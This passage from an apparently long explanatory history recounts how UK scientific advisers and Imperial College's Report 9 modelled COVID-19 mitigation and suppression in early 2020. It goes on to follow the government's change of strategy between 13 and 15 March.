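Whitty immediately responded that the strongest combinations might push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when other respiratory infections are common and hospitals are already under strain. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked for modelling of policies that would flatten the curve without causing a second peak. This in effect excluded suppression, which nearly always risks a second peak.

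Whitty's concern made sense if the measures had to end before a vaccine was ready. That depended on how long people could keep to the measures and how soon a vaccine would come. Ferguson does not recall SAGE seriously discussing when a vaccine might be ready until late March or early April.

SAGE first saw projections of hospital demand and deaths under mitigation on 3 March. Imperial and LSHTM had produced them independently and reached similar results, which answered the earlier objection to relying on one group. According to a summary paper for the meeting, demand for beds in the reasonable worst case would "still greatly exceed supply" whatever the measures achieved. SAGE's main follow-up question was when to start mitigation for the best effect. Two days later it had papers on this from Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge. In its paper, Imperial examined whether each local authority should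 start measures when demand at its own hospitals reached a threshold.

At the same meeting, on 5 March, SAGE acknowledged for the first time that the virus was spreading within the UK. It still recorded that there were "currently no scientific grounds to move away from containment efforts". Ferguson disagreed with this too. He recalls that Whitty was uncomfortable with the UK becoming the first European country to give up containment, though he says his memory may be imperfect.

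### Riley's case against mitigation

Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, argued in a 9 March draft for the modelling committee that the mitigation strategy would probably not achieve even its own aim of ending the epidemic within a few months (Riley, 2020).

The argument depends on how people would behave once intensive care units were full and those who caught the virus were much more likely to die. Riley expected people to avoid each other whatever the official policy, as they had during outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola. If mitigation had already reduced R to 1.3, cutting transmission by another 23% would bring it to 1. An epidemic with R close to 1 neither grows nor shrinks quickly, so it could last the full 18 months until a vaccine might be ready, with hospitals full and much of the economy idle because people were afraid. At the end, most of the population would still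 be susceptible. Mitigation would then have lost its main advantage over suppression, which was that it had a clear end.

Riley illustrated this with a simple model of 66 million people and an R0 of 2. He assumed an IFR of 1% while critical care was available and 5% when it was not. The last column below shows the deaths recalculated with an IFR of 1% throughout.

| Scenario, first 18 months | Infections | Deaths, Riley | Deaths at 1% |
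|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 53.2 million | 2.65 million | 532,000 |
| Mitigation works as planned | 34.9 million | 1.74 million | 349,000 |
| Mitigation fails when intensive care is full | 9.2 million | 446,000 | 92,000 |
| As above, but people react only at twice capacity | 16.7 million | 807,000 | 167,000 |
| As above, but people react at capacity and R falls only to 1.1 | 16.9 million | 834,000 | 169,000 |
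| Suppression works | 274,000 | 2,670 | 2,700 |

About four fifths of the deaths in the first five rows come from the 5% assumption. Ferguson found a rise of that size plausible in principle but hard to defend in detail. He also thought the historical record did not support the idea that fear would prolong an epidemic by a year or more. Later events mostly supported his view. Fatality rates rose when hospitals were under pressure, but by less than Riley had assumed, and waves in countries with few restrictions were short. Bulgaria had lifted most of its measures by the autumn of 2020, and 0.25% of its population died in November and December alone.

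Riley's ranking of the strategies does not depend on the 5% figure. With an IFR of 1% throughout, the least deadly of the other scenarios still leads to about 34 times as many deaths as suppression. His argument is weaker in assuming that a country could keep suppression going for 18 months, which the rest of SAGE doubted. He acknowledged that suppression might fail.

He concluded that governments should abandon mitigation and begin with a fixed period of strict social distancing, to gain time for detailed planning. SPI-M-O considered the paper on 11 March. SAGE considered it only on 16 March, when ministers had already largely decided to change course.

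Riley described countries such as the UK as planning for their populations to reach "no more than the required herd immunity", the level at which infections stop growing without any measures. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), Whitty rejects the idea that this was ever the aim, calling it "a clearly ridiculous goal of policy" and a very dangerous one. The disagreement is partly about whether herd immunity was an aim or a consequence of the policy. In a single mitigated wave, infections fall because enough people have become immune, whether or not anyone intended that.

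### The question to Number 10

By early March, Ferguson felt that officials were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. At the SAGE meeting of 10 March, he asked the attendees from Number 10, the prime minister's office, if they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. In an ordinary year, about 1,650 people die in the UK each day from all causes. SAGE had been seeing projections of deaths for a week, and Ferguson was trying to get his listeners to imagine what those existing projections meant. This is close to the reverse of the popular account, because he turned to a verbal appeal after the projections had failed to convince officials.

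Later that day he emailed Ben Warner, an adviser at Number 10, and attached an Imperial paper on when to start the measures. He did not ask for a lockdown. He wrote that if the prime minister and cabinet understood what was likely to happen and still wished to continue, their decision would have a rational basis that the science supported. He warned that mass social distancing and shutdowns could be worse than the disease, and that nobody knew whether a country could keep up Chinese or Italian measures until there was a vaccine. He thought the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, find its consequences unacceptable and then switch strategy in the middle of a national crisis. If ministers could not accept the projected deaths, he wrote, "that message needs to come down from the top now".

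The email shows how reluctant Ferguson was to recommend a policy. SAGE's organisers repeatedly told its members that their role was to give scientific advice, not policy advice. Ferguson agreed, because he believes that scientists have no more democratic right to decide policy than any other citizen. Until the week of 9 March he therefore expressed his concerns only in measured terms. He and Riley had been discussing since late February how far scientists should argue for particular policies, and they disagreed.

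There is a good case for that restraint, but it worked badly when ministers had not given SAGE clear goals. The modellers sent politicians projections without calling any outcome unacceptable, and waited for them to say which outcomes they would not accept. So a plan that would lead to thousands of deaths a day could pass through several committees without anybody having to reject or defend it.

Whitty thought Ferguson's paper sensible, although he would have liked a copy of the email. He told the inquiry that Vallance had already passed on Ferguson's views accurately, and that the government had the information and knew SAGE members felt urgency was needed. He thought the problem was a "relatively widespread lack of understanding" of exponential growth. By 12 March the UK had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Whitty said many people in Downing Street could not see how such small numbers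 would become very large so quickly, though he counted Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, among those who could. This is one official's recollection, but Lammers and colleagues found the same misjudgement in their online experiments that month.

On 12 March Ferguson, Edmunds and Jeremy Farrar, the head of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, discussed the progress of the government's planning by email. The emails include a complaint about "an obsession with not getting an autumn/winter epidemic", the concern Whitty had raised on 25 February. They also include a call for much stricter measures, "not necessarily now but then very soon". Even these three, who were among the most worried people on SAGE, did not all want the government to act that day.

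### Data that were two weeks behind

The advisers also had less time than they thought. Until late February the UK mainly tested travellers with symptoms and their contacts. On 11 February SAGE recorded that all eight confirmed UK cases had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson considered this true by definition, because people had to have recently travelled to a high-risk area to qualify for a test. He worried that the statement would encourage complacency.

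On 25 February a sample of hospitals and family doctors began testing other patients, and by 4 March they had found four cases with no link to travel. On 6 March Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracking the epidemic, gave the modellers their first detailed list of patients. It covered 116 of the 164 cases reported by then, and all but eight of the 116 were travellers or their contacts. On 12 March Ferguson sent members of his team to help the agency, and they reported chaos in how it organised its data.

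SAGE noted on 13 March that the data for its models arrived five to seven days late. If infections double every four days, this delay makes an epidemic look between 2.4 and 3.4 times smaller than it is. Missing patients were an even bigger problem. The detailed list of 11 March included 16 people in hospital whose infections had no link to travel. Even if that number had doubled every three days, it would have reached only about 160 by 21 March, when hospitals reported 2,156 patients, more than 13 times as many. The earlier list must therefore have missed over 90% of the patients. A factor of 13 is nearly four doublings, so with a four-day doubling time the epidemic was about two weeks further along than it appeared from the list. That is a serious error for any strategy, particularly mitigation, which depends heavily on timing.

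Edmunds and Ferguson had a rough way to estimate the infections that tests did not find. If 1% of infected people die, each death represents about 100 infections. People typically died about two weeks after their symptoms began, and the epidemic would have grown about tenfold in that time, so each death suggested about 1,000 current infections. On this basis, SAGE estimated on 10 March that the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases, at least 15 times the previous day's official count. Ferguson now considers that a substantial underestimate, because doctors had probably failed to identify many early deaths as COVID-19.

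### Why the reported cases seemed to double every three days

Limited testing hid the size of the epidemic, but the rapid expansion of testing made it seem to grow faster than it did. Total reported cases in the UK rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which gives a doubling time of about 3.1 days. Several public websites, and one or two of the groups on SPI-M-O, fitted straight lines to such totals on a logarithmic scale and got similar doubling times.

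Laboratories carried out an average of 1,956 tests a day in the week to 8 March and 5,255 a day in the following week, 2.7 times as many. If infections had not grown and the extra tests had gone to the same sorts of people, new cases would still have risen 2.7-fold in a week, equivalent to doubling every five days. No simple correction removes this effect from the actual case counts, because testing was also shifting from travellers to hospital patients.

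Counts of new hospital patients with the virus are a better guide, since they depend less on who can get a test. English hospitals reported 2,836 in the week from 16 to 22 March and 9,117 in the next. This gives a doubling time of 4.2 days, although the measures the government announced on 16 March may already have slowed the growth a little. Ferguson's own estimate was about four days. A doubling time of four days multiplies infections by 128 over four weeks, while one of 3.1 days multiplies them by more than 500. Anyone who projected the epidemic from the public totals in mid-March would have started with far too few infections and made them grow too fast, so the projection could have come out about right only by luck.

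## What Report 9 modelled and projected

Ferguson and colleagues wrote Report 9 between 12 and 16 March 2020, while official data still made the British epidemic look about two weeks less advanced than it was. Much of the report covered mitigation modelling that SAGE had already seen. The suppression results were newer, because the team had only just begun to model that strategy systematically. Ferguson says the report was mainly meant to explain how mitigation differs from suppression, and to show that any strategy that left R above 1 would probably overwhelm hospitals.

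### How CovidSim works

Ferguson's group built the program in 2005 to study pandemic influenza. According to *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, it was one of three models that informed the US federal plan for a flu pandemic. In early 2020 the team gave it new parameters and added detailed modelling of who would need a hospital bed and for how long.

CovidSim is an individual-based model, so it follows each simulated person separately, whereas the standard epidemic model tracks only the totals of susceptible, infectious and recovered people. *An agent-based modelling approach to investigate the impact of gender on tuberculosis* (2026) describes CovidSim's map as a grid of squares, each 1/120 of a degree of latitude wide, or a little under a kilometre. The program fills the squares with people according to population density and groups them into households that match the census in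 size and age. It then assigns people to schools, universities or workplaces, using data on class sizes, workplace sizes and commuting distances.

*Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (2022), a documented rewrite of CovidSim, describes how infection spreads within a household. For each infectious person, the program calculates a "force of infection" for every susceptible person in the same home, which serves as the probability of catching the virus in that time step. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the susceptible person becomes infected if the number is lower than the force of infection. People can also catch the virus at school, at work or from random contacts in the community, where the chance depends on how far apart two people live.

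Nobody yet had good data on where people caught COVID-19, so Ferguson and colleagues relied on surveys of social contact and on past influenza pandemics. They doubled contacts in schools to reproduce the infection rates seen among children in those pandemics. In the model, about a third of transmission happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

In the model, symptoms appeared an average of 5.1 days after infection, and people became infectious 12 hours before symptoms began. A third of infected people never had noticeable symptoms and were a third less infectious than the rest. Infectiousness also varied greatly from person to person, following a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a shape parameter of 0.25. The most infectious fifth of people accounted for about 80% of all infectiousness, so the simulation had superspreaders. Anyone who recovered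 was immune for the period modelled.

Report 9 started its simulated epidemic by introducing infections from early January, at a rate that doubled every five days. It adjusted the number of infections introduced until the simulation matched the deaths recorded by 14 March. Great Britain had recorded 20 by then.

### From infection to intensive care

In the model, the risk of severe illness depended on age. An infected person in their twenties had a 0.03% chance of dying, and one over 80 had a 9.3% chance, about 300 times as high. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) derived the original figures from Chinese cases and evacuation flights, and the Imperial team adjusted them to the British population.

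| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 (range 2.0 to 2.6) | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| IFR | 0.9% | Verity and colleagues, adjusted for age |
| Infections that need hospital care | 4.4% | Verity and colleagues, scaled to the rates expected among the over-80s in Britain and the US |
| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from the UK, China and Italy |
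| Critical care patients who die | 50% | Opinion of clinical experts |
| Time in critical care | 10 days | Opinion of clinical experts |

Out of 10,000 infected people, 440 go to hospital and 132 of them need critical care. Half of those 132 die. About 24 others die without needing critical care, which brings the total to 90.

The critique *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* points out that Report 9's severity figures rested on a preprint by the same team, including Ferguson. That was a fair reason to want a second opinion in March, and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had already supplied one.

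The assumption that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care was the newest and least documented input. Ferguson's team adopted it on 14 March, citing a personal communication from a clinician, Nicholas Hart. The report gives this change as one reason why the UK had only just concluded that mitigation would fail, and says that earlier planning estimates "assumed half the demand now estimated". This is true of demand per hospital patient. But the modellers had also nearly halved the share of infected people who need a hospital bed, so critical care demand per infection had barely changed. The revision therefore doesn't explain much of the change of mind.

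### Five measures and their assumed effects

Report 9 modelled five interventions, alone and in combination. For each, it specified how contacts would fall in some places and rise in others, since people who stay away from work or school spend more time at home.

| Measure | Assumed effect on contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Case isolation: people with symptoms stay home for 7 days | Down 75% outside the household | 70% |
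| Household quarantine: everyone living with them stays home for 14 days | Down 75% in the community, doubled at home | 50% of households |
| Distancing of people over 70 | Down 50% at work and 75% elsewhere, up 25% at home | 75% |
| Distancing of the whole population | Down 25% at work and 75% in the community, unchanged at school, up 25% at home | Included in the effect |
| Closure of all schools and 75% of universities | Up 50% at home for students' families, up 25% in the community | Not applicable |

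Report 9 also modelled stopping mass gatherings and projected little effect, because people spend much less time at such events than at home, at work or in places like bars and restaurants.

Most of these percentages were educated guesses. In the 25 February paper that first combined such measures for SAGE, the team had written that "we do not have reliable estimates of the impact of these policies", except for school closure. Report 9 describes its assumptions as plausible and largely pessimistic, and says the model reproduces effects seen in earlier epidemiological studies. But no such study had covered a whole country cutting its social contacts by three quarters for months.

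### No action and mitigation

The model projected that if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus. About 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with daily deaths peaking after about three months. The American figure is lower in proportion to population because Americans are younger on average. The US epidemic would also be more spread out, since the states would have outbreaks at different times.

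Report 9 projected that in an uncontrolled epidemic, British hospitals would run out of critical care beds as early as the second week of April. At the peak, patients would need about 180,000 beds, while the health service expected to have about 5,000 after emergency expansion.

For mitigation, the team assumed that measures would last three months, or four for people over 70, and would start when the number of critical care cases reached a chosen trigger. With R0 at 2.4 and the earliest trigger, the results for Great Britain were:

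| Measures for three months | Peak critical care beds | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing schools and universities | 156,000 | 501,000 |
| Case isolation | 122,000 | 421,000 |
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 85,000 | 349,000 |
| The same, plus distancing of the whole population | 123,000 | 443,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of over-70s | 61,000 | 258,000 |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 57,000 | 363,000 |

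The report calls the policy in the fifth row the optimal mitigation policy. It cuts the peak by two thirds and deaths by half, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. Distancing by the over-70s does little to slow the virus, but it shifts infections towards people less likely to die.

Adding distancing by the whole population to isolation and quarantine raises deaths by 94,000 (fourth row), and adding school closures to the best mixture raises them by 105,000 (sixth row). This happens because all the measures except those for the over-70s end after three months, and stronger ones lead to a larger second wave once they end, as the team had warned SAGE on 25 February. Starting the measures later reduces deaths slightly. The result for schools depends on reopening them on a fixed date, so the table is not evidence that closing schools in itself kills people.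 Still, *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later modelling study of 74 countries, also put the median effect of British school closures at a 7% increase in deaths.

Report 9 projected that demand for beds would far exceed capacity even under the best mitigation policy, but its text and appendix differ on how far. The text says at least eightfold, while the appendix shows a need for about 60,000 beds, 12 times the 5,000 available. The text attributes its lower figure to a "more optimistic scenario" for critical care that the report does not set out, which may explain the gap.

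### The capacity line drawn to scale

Report 9 plotted these results as critical care beds in use per 100,000 people, with one curve for each policy, blue shading for the months when measures were in force, and a red line for surge capacity. The uncontrolled epidemic peaks at nearly 280 beds and the best mitigation at a little over 90. The red line sits at about 8, just above the horizontal axis.

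This is the "flatten the curve" chart with numbers on it, but it leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Every mitigation curve rises far above the capacity line, and only suppression could bring demand down to it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9* collected comments from outside scientists that week. In it, Tim Colbourn, a global health researcher at University College London, wrote that the 5,000 beds looked "so frighteningly few" in the graphs and called for a massive increase.

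A second graph shows suppression lasting five months. Its scale has to fit the uncontrolled epidemic, so the suppressed curves are almost invisible while the measures last, and an added panel enlarges the bottom of the graph. After the measures end in September, infections rise again and produce a large epidemic later in the year. More successful suppression leads to a larger later wave. Imperial College London's announcement, *COVID-19*, reproduced this graph with a caption that began "Flattening the curve", although that was the slogan for the strategy the report rejected.

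### Suppression switched on and off

Because a five-month suppression only postponed the epidemic, Report 9 also modelled an adaptive policy lasting two years. Case isolation, and household quarantine where it was used, stayed in force throughout. Distancing and school closures began whenever weekly new critical care cases passed an "on" trigger, and stopped when those cases fell to a quarter of that level. Critical care cases were a good signal because hospitals tested almost all of those patients.

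The report illustrates the policy with a graph of weekly critical care cases, which rise and fall in waves. Blocks below the curve mark when the measures are on. The graph assumes an R0 of 2.2. Each time weekly cases reach the "on" trigger of 100, the measures return, but cases keep rising for two to three weeks because the people about to fall seriously ill have already caught the virus. When cases fall to the "off" trigger of 50, the measures stop and another wave begins. The measures are in force for about two thirds of the time.

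The main results for Great Britain over two years are below, for the lowest and highest of the five triggers the team tested. Every package includes case isolation and distancing by the whole population.

| R0 | "On" trigger (weekly critical care cases) | Deaths, with household quarantine | Deaths, with school closure | Deaths, with both | Peak critical care beds, with both | Time distancing is in force, with both |
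|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60 | 47,000 | 6,400 | 5,600 | 920 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 400 | 44,000 | 30,000 | 26,000 | 2,700 | 55% |
| 2.2 | 60 | 62,000 | 9,700 | 6,900 | 1,100 | 70% |
| 2.2 | 400 | 68,000 | 39,000 | 31,000 | 3,400 | 62% |
| 2.4 | 60 | 85,000 | 12,000 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 2.4 | 400 | 98,000 | 53,000 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |
| 2.6 | 60 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 1,400 | 85% |
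| 2.6 | 400 | 120,000 | 71,000 | 48,000 | 5,600 | 76% |

If cases double every four days, they grow from 60 a week to 400 in about 11 days. With an R0 of 2.4, triggering all the measures at 400 a week instead of 60 raises projected deaths from 8,700 to 39,000. Report 9 recommended acting before critical care admissions exceeded 200 a week.

The duration of the measures matters even more. With case isolation, household quarantine and general distancing, about 440,000 people die if the government lifts the measures after three months, and fewer than 100,000 die if it brings distancing back whenever cases rise. But this comparison covers only two years. If only 8,700 people died, roughly 1 to 2% of the population would have caught the virus, and nearly everyone else would still be susceptible. Suppression therefore needed a vaccine, and Ferguson and colleagues warned that the first vaccines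 might not work well. They wrote that it was "not at all certain" that suppression would succeed in the long term. Colbourn also questioned whether it would, since no country had ever kept up such measures for 18 months.

The report was also inconsistent about whether suppression required closing schools. Its summary lists distancing, case isolation and household quarantine as the minimum, and says school closures "may" have to supplement them. Its discussion instead lists distancing, case isolation and school closures. The table supports the discussion. At an R0 of 2.4, with household quarantine in place of school closures, demand peaks at about 11,000 critical care beds, more than twice the number available. This was one of the report's most practical points for ministers deciding whether to close schools, and a reader of the summary could easily have missed it.

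### Why the main conclusion does not need CovidSim

The conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals follows from a short calculation. With an R0 of 2.4, a single wave has to infect at least 58% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people, or about 38 million, to produce herd immunity. According to the report's inputs, 1.32% of those infected need critical care for ten days each, which comes to about 5 million bed-days. Treating them all in 5,000 beds would take 2.7 years, even if patients arrived at a steady rate that kept every bed full, which would not happen in a real epidemic.

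Only very large errors in the inputs would change this conclusion. Projected deaths are proportional to the IFR, and projected bed demand is proportional to the share of infected people who need a bed. If the virus were only a third as severe in both respects, patients would still need 20,000 critical care beds under the best mitigation policy, four times the supply, and about 86,000 people would die. Ferguson argues that the conclusion would have held with an IFR of 0.3% or even lower. He regrets not explaining in the report that deaths scale with the IFR, though he believes SAGE members understood it.

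This also answers much of the concern about undetected infections. Ian Hall, a professor of molecular medicine at Nottingham who thought the assumptions reasonable, told the Science Media Centre that the fatality rates might be too high if many infected people had no symptoms. Hall was right, but mitigation would have been workable only if there were several times more such people than the team believed.

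R0 matters less. Over the range from 2.0 to 2.6, projected deaths without action go from 410,000 to 550,000.

Simpler models gave much the same results. Ferguson's team later projected the effects of both strategies for every country using the final-size equation and a compartmental model, which tracks groups instead of individuals. Their results for the UK were almost identical to those in Report 9. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine also got very similar results from their own compartmental model. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that complex models add little for setting policy, because their extra parameters increase uncertainty and most policymakers find them harder to understand.

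That argument is convincing for the choice between mitigation and suppression, but less convincing for the choice of measures. A compartmental model generally represents any measure as a cut in the average number of contacts, whose size the modeller has to supply. CovidSim could simulate what happens when a family stays home together for two weeks, which is why the team used it. But those results depend on assumptions about compliance and contacts that nobody could check at the time, so the suppression table deserves much less confidence than the claim that mitigation would fail.

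The report's recommendation also went beyond its modelling. Ferguson and colleagues call suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time", although they say earlier that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. The model can show that hospitals would run out of beds, but whether that is worse than two years of intermittent closures is also a judgement about economic and ethical consequences. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025) notes that even years later researchers had done comparatively little to compare the total costs of mitigation with those of suppression or elimination.

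### What the model left out

Report 9 did not model a lockdown, although it is often associated with one. The word appears once, in a remark that all four suppression measures together would have the largest effect "short of a complete lockdown", which would also stop people going to work. The report assumed that contacts at work would fall by only a quarter under its strictest package. Ferguson thinks this package resembled the measures the prime minister announced between 16 and 20 March more than the lockdown of 23 March. The report also did not discuss whether measures should be compulsory.

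In his statement to the inquiry, Ferguson stands by the report's conclusions but lists several limitations, some of which made suppression look easier than it was. The British epidemic grew faster than the team had assumed, partly because of a mutation in the European strain, and he later estimated R0 at 2.8 to 3. With an R0 of 3, measures have to block 67% of transmission to stop growth, compared with 58% for an R0 of 2.4. He concludes that with R0 that high, only the strictest modelled package could have been expected to bring R below 1. That package included school closures, and the model probably exaggerated their effect because it assumed that children caught the virus as easily as adults. When the report came out, Stephen Griffin, a virus researcher at Leeds, noted that little data supported this assumption.

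The epidemic was also further along than in the simulation. By 22 March, British hospitals had passed 400 new critical care cases in a week, the latest trigger in the table. The UK therefore began suppression later than in any of the report's scenarios, and the scenarios' projected death tolls for the first wave were too low.

Other errors made the projected demand for beds too high. Fewer infected people needed hospital care than the team had assumed, and patients spent less than the assumed ten days in intensive care. Ferguson suggests hospitals may have kept stays short partly because they were rationing care. In the model, every severely ill person also went to hospital, but over 3,000 people died in private homes and many more in care homes. The model did not include care homes until May.

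That omission also matters for the best mitigation policy, which assumed that people over 70 could cut most of their contacts while everyone else lived roughly as normal. Ferguson considered this optimistic, because the frailest people depend on carers who visit or live with them. He kept the assumption to show that hospitals would be overwhelmed even if protecting the old worked well.

With more time, the team would have tested a wider range of assumptions about how well distancing and quarantine work. The size of the program made this difficult. According to *COVID sim*, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis's public repository for the code, a run for the whole UK needs about 20 gigabytes of memory and works best on a machine with 24 to 32 processor cores. With a simpler model, the team could have tried many more combinations in the same few days.

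### The dispute over the no-action scenario

The model also assumed that fear would not change people's behaviour. Unless a policy restricted contact, simulated people kept meeting as usual while thousands died each day. Ferguson explains that nobody had a validated model of how people change their behaviour during an epidemic.

Some critics have called the no-action scenario unnecessary or alarmist. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* notes that Ferguson repeated the scenario's figures in interviews, and that press coverage the next day described the briefing as "jaw-dropping" and the data as "terrifying". Ferguson replies that epidemiologists routinely include such a scenario, and that the projection of 510,000 deaths was probably too low because it assumed hospitals would keep functioning.

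He is right that a comparison needs a baseline, but an epidemic in which nobody reacts is a poor one for judging a government's decision. Without government action, a frightened public would have acted on its own. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, found that adding even a small behavioural response to a simple model could delay the peak by up to 50%. If voluntary caution would have saved some of the 510,000, subtracting the deaths under suppression from that number overstates how many lives the policy saved. Nobody could have known in March 2020 how many people voluntary caution would have saved.

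The modellers' language made the confusion worse. The report says "we would predict" 510,000 deaths, and the page that hosts CovidSim's code describes its output as "quantitative forecasts". The clearest warning came only after the UK had been through its first lockdown. On 12 June, the government published the version of the report that SAGE had considered, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), with a note that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast".

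## The UK change of strategy from 13 to 23 March 2020

On Thursday 12 March 2020 Vallance told COBR that the government was not trying to suppress the virus completely. According to minutes quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Evidence about the Likely Impact on the NHS*, he said this was impossible and would probably lead to a larger second peak later in the year. By Sunday evening he had changed his mind. In *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance*, Vallance (2023) recalls telling ministers that day that the country urgently needed a lockdown.

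The government gave up mitigation over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. The two decisions had partly different causes.

### The hospitals' answer on 13 March

SAGE met on Friday 13 March, having just realised that late data had hidden many cases. The minutes still describe the UK as on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak". Ferguson remembers the meeting as tense and heated at times. He asked NHS England's representatives whether hospitals could cope with the patient numbers in any of the mitigation scenarios SAGE had reviewed, even with every extra bed they could open, and they clearly said no. NHS staff had told him this informally, but he had never heard them say it at SAGE.

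Parts of the government already had the figures. *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023) quotes Warner's notes from a Cabinet Office meeting on 8 March, where someone reported that the peak would need 90,000 critical care beds and that the country had 7,000. On 3 March, SAGE had seen a paper forecasting that demand would greatly exceed supply. The new development on 13 March was that the people who ran the hospitals told SAGE, the committee that advised ministers, that they would not be able to cope.

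Even then, some members did not know where the limit on hospital capacity lay. On 15 March Angela McLean, chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, sent SAGE a sketch of a tall epidemic curve and a flattened one, with two possible lines for hospital capacity. She wrote that she did not think she had heard the modellers or the NHS say where capacity lay relative to the forecast number of cases. If capacity was near the lower line, the options included a lockdown. The popular "flatten the curve" charts did not give this information either.

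Warner, who attended SAGE as an observer from Number 10, believes he asked on 13 March whether the planned measures would be enough. Farrar, Ferguson and Edmunds insisted they would not. Edmunds had brought a paper on short lockdowns that would start whenever intensive care came under strain. The minutes record only a "risk" that the measures would not reduce demand enough, and a request for SPI-M to look at stronger ones.

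David Halpern, who led the government's behavioural science unit, wrote "We are not ready" during the meeting, and Warner replaced the last two words with an expletive. Halpern later described "a cracking in the confidence" on people's faces, as reported in The Independent's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK’s readiness for Covid*. The next day Farrar asked Vallance whether the minutes conveyed the urgency in the room. Vallance replied that he had made the urgency clear to politicians in person, but anyone who relied on the minutes would probably have missed it.

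### The whiteboards

That Friday evening, Warner argued to Cummings and officials in the prime minister's office that the UK should switch from mitigation to suppression. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, joined them. Warner drew three curves on a whiteboard: a steep one for an uncontrolled epidemic, a lower one labelled "our plan", and a wavy one labelled "Plan B" that stayed within NHS capacity. Notes beside the graph listed the assumptions that there would be no vaccine in 2020 and that the death rate would double if the NHS collapsed.

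On Saturday 14 March, Warner drew a second set of graphs with his brother Marc, who ran the data science company Faculty, and Laura Pimpin, an epidemiologist at the health company Babylon. Cummings wheeled the board into Johnson's office. The top graph showed an epidemic without measures, in which more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. The middle graph showed the current plan, with a lower curve that still exceeded hospital capacity. The bottom graph, labelled the actual plan, showed a lockdown and extra beds together keeping demand within capacity.

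The middle graph also had a line branching off the curve. Warner thinks someone added this line during the meeting. It showed the government locking down once hospitals were full, with deaths rising for another two weeks before they fell. The graph therefore compared locking down early with locking down late, whereas the usual "flatten the curve" chart compares acting with not acting. If ministers were going to lock down anyway once hospitals filled up, waiting would only add deaths. Ferguson had warned Warner on 10 March about such a forced change of strategy.

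Warner explained to Johnson that full hospitals would also be unable to treat heart attacks and other emergencies, so deaths would exceed the number implied by the infection fatality ratio. Warner recalls broad agreement, including from Johnson, that the government should move quickly to suppression. His list of those present includes Lee Cain, the director of communications, but not Vallance or Whitty. Cain told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he advised Johnson on strategy as well as presentation.

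Warner's case on the whiteboard against the current plan relied on an Imperial modelling paper dated 6 March and NHS slides on bed numbers. From these sources, he, his brother and Pimpin estimated in a written briefing that even the best mix of measures under consideration would leave hospitals 200,000 beds short at the peak. But the suppression line was drawn freehand, and Warner knows of no modelling of the measures needed for suppression before Ferguson's work reached Vallance and Whitty on 15 March. If his memory is right, Johnson accepted suppression on the basis of a sketch. Imperial's earlier papers had included packages of measures that might bring R below 1, but SAGE had not pursued them.

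The official record of that Saturday is much more cautious. Vallance and Whitty met Johnson in the morning, and the summary of their meeting mentions only that measures might have to start sooner than planned, stressing that any new steps would fit the framework announced on Thursday. On Sunday, however, Cummings told Johnson in a message that Vallance supported "what will NEVER be discussed as Plan B". He summarised the plan as doing whatever was needed to stop the NHS collapsing and gain time to expand it. BBC News published the message in *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. It is good evidence that a new strategy existed by Sunday. It also suggests that official papers contain so little about one because Johnson's aides did not intend to present it as a change.

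### The emails and decisions of 15 March

The scientists were separately reaching a similar conclusion. On Saturday morning Vallance emailed Edmunds, Ferguson and Medley that he wanted "to push for faster action", and they broadly agreed. His office also asked Ferguson for simple slides comparing hospital demand under mitigation and suppression, which Ferguson sent the same day. The government's record of the slides, *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID19) intervention strategies* (2020), describes them as an extract from the paper that became Report 9.

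Ferguson believes that senior ministers saw the slides on Sunday morning. Vallance places that day's meetings with Johnson in the afternoon, and says only that he and Whitty sent Cummings slides that they and others had worked on over the weekend, so ministers may not have seen Ferguson's version. But his results clearly reached the centre of government, because a COVID-19 dashboard dated 15 March already contained Report 9's finding that the epidemic would overwhelm critical care even under the best mitigation policy. According to the dashboard, stronger measures had to begin within two weeks, or three at most, and might have to continue on and off into 2021.

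At 3:36 on Sunday morning, Ferguson sent Vallance and Whitty an email marked "Urgent". He had compared the NHS's latest capacity figures with his models. To stay within that capacity, the UK would at least have to close schools and universities, isolate cases at home and cut contacts outside home and work by 75% or more. As far as he could see, that meant closing bars, restaurants, cinemas and non-essential shops. The measures would have to start before intensive care admissions passed 250 a week. He guessed this was less than two weeks away, although the data were too poor to tell.

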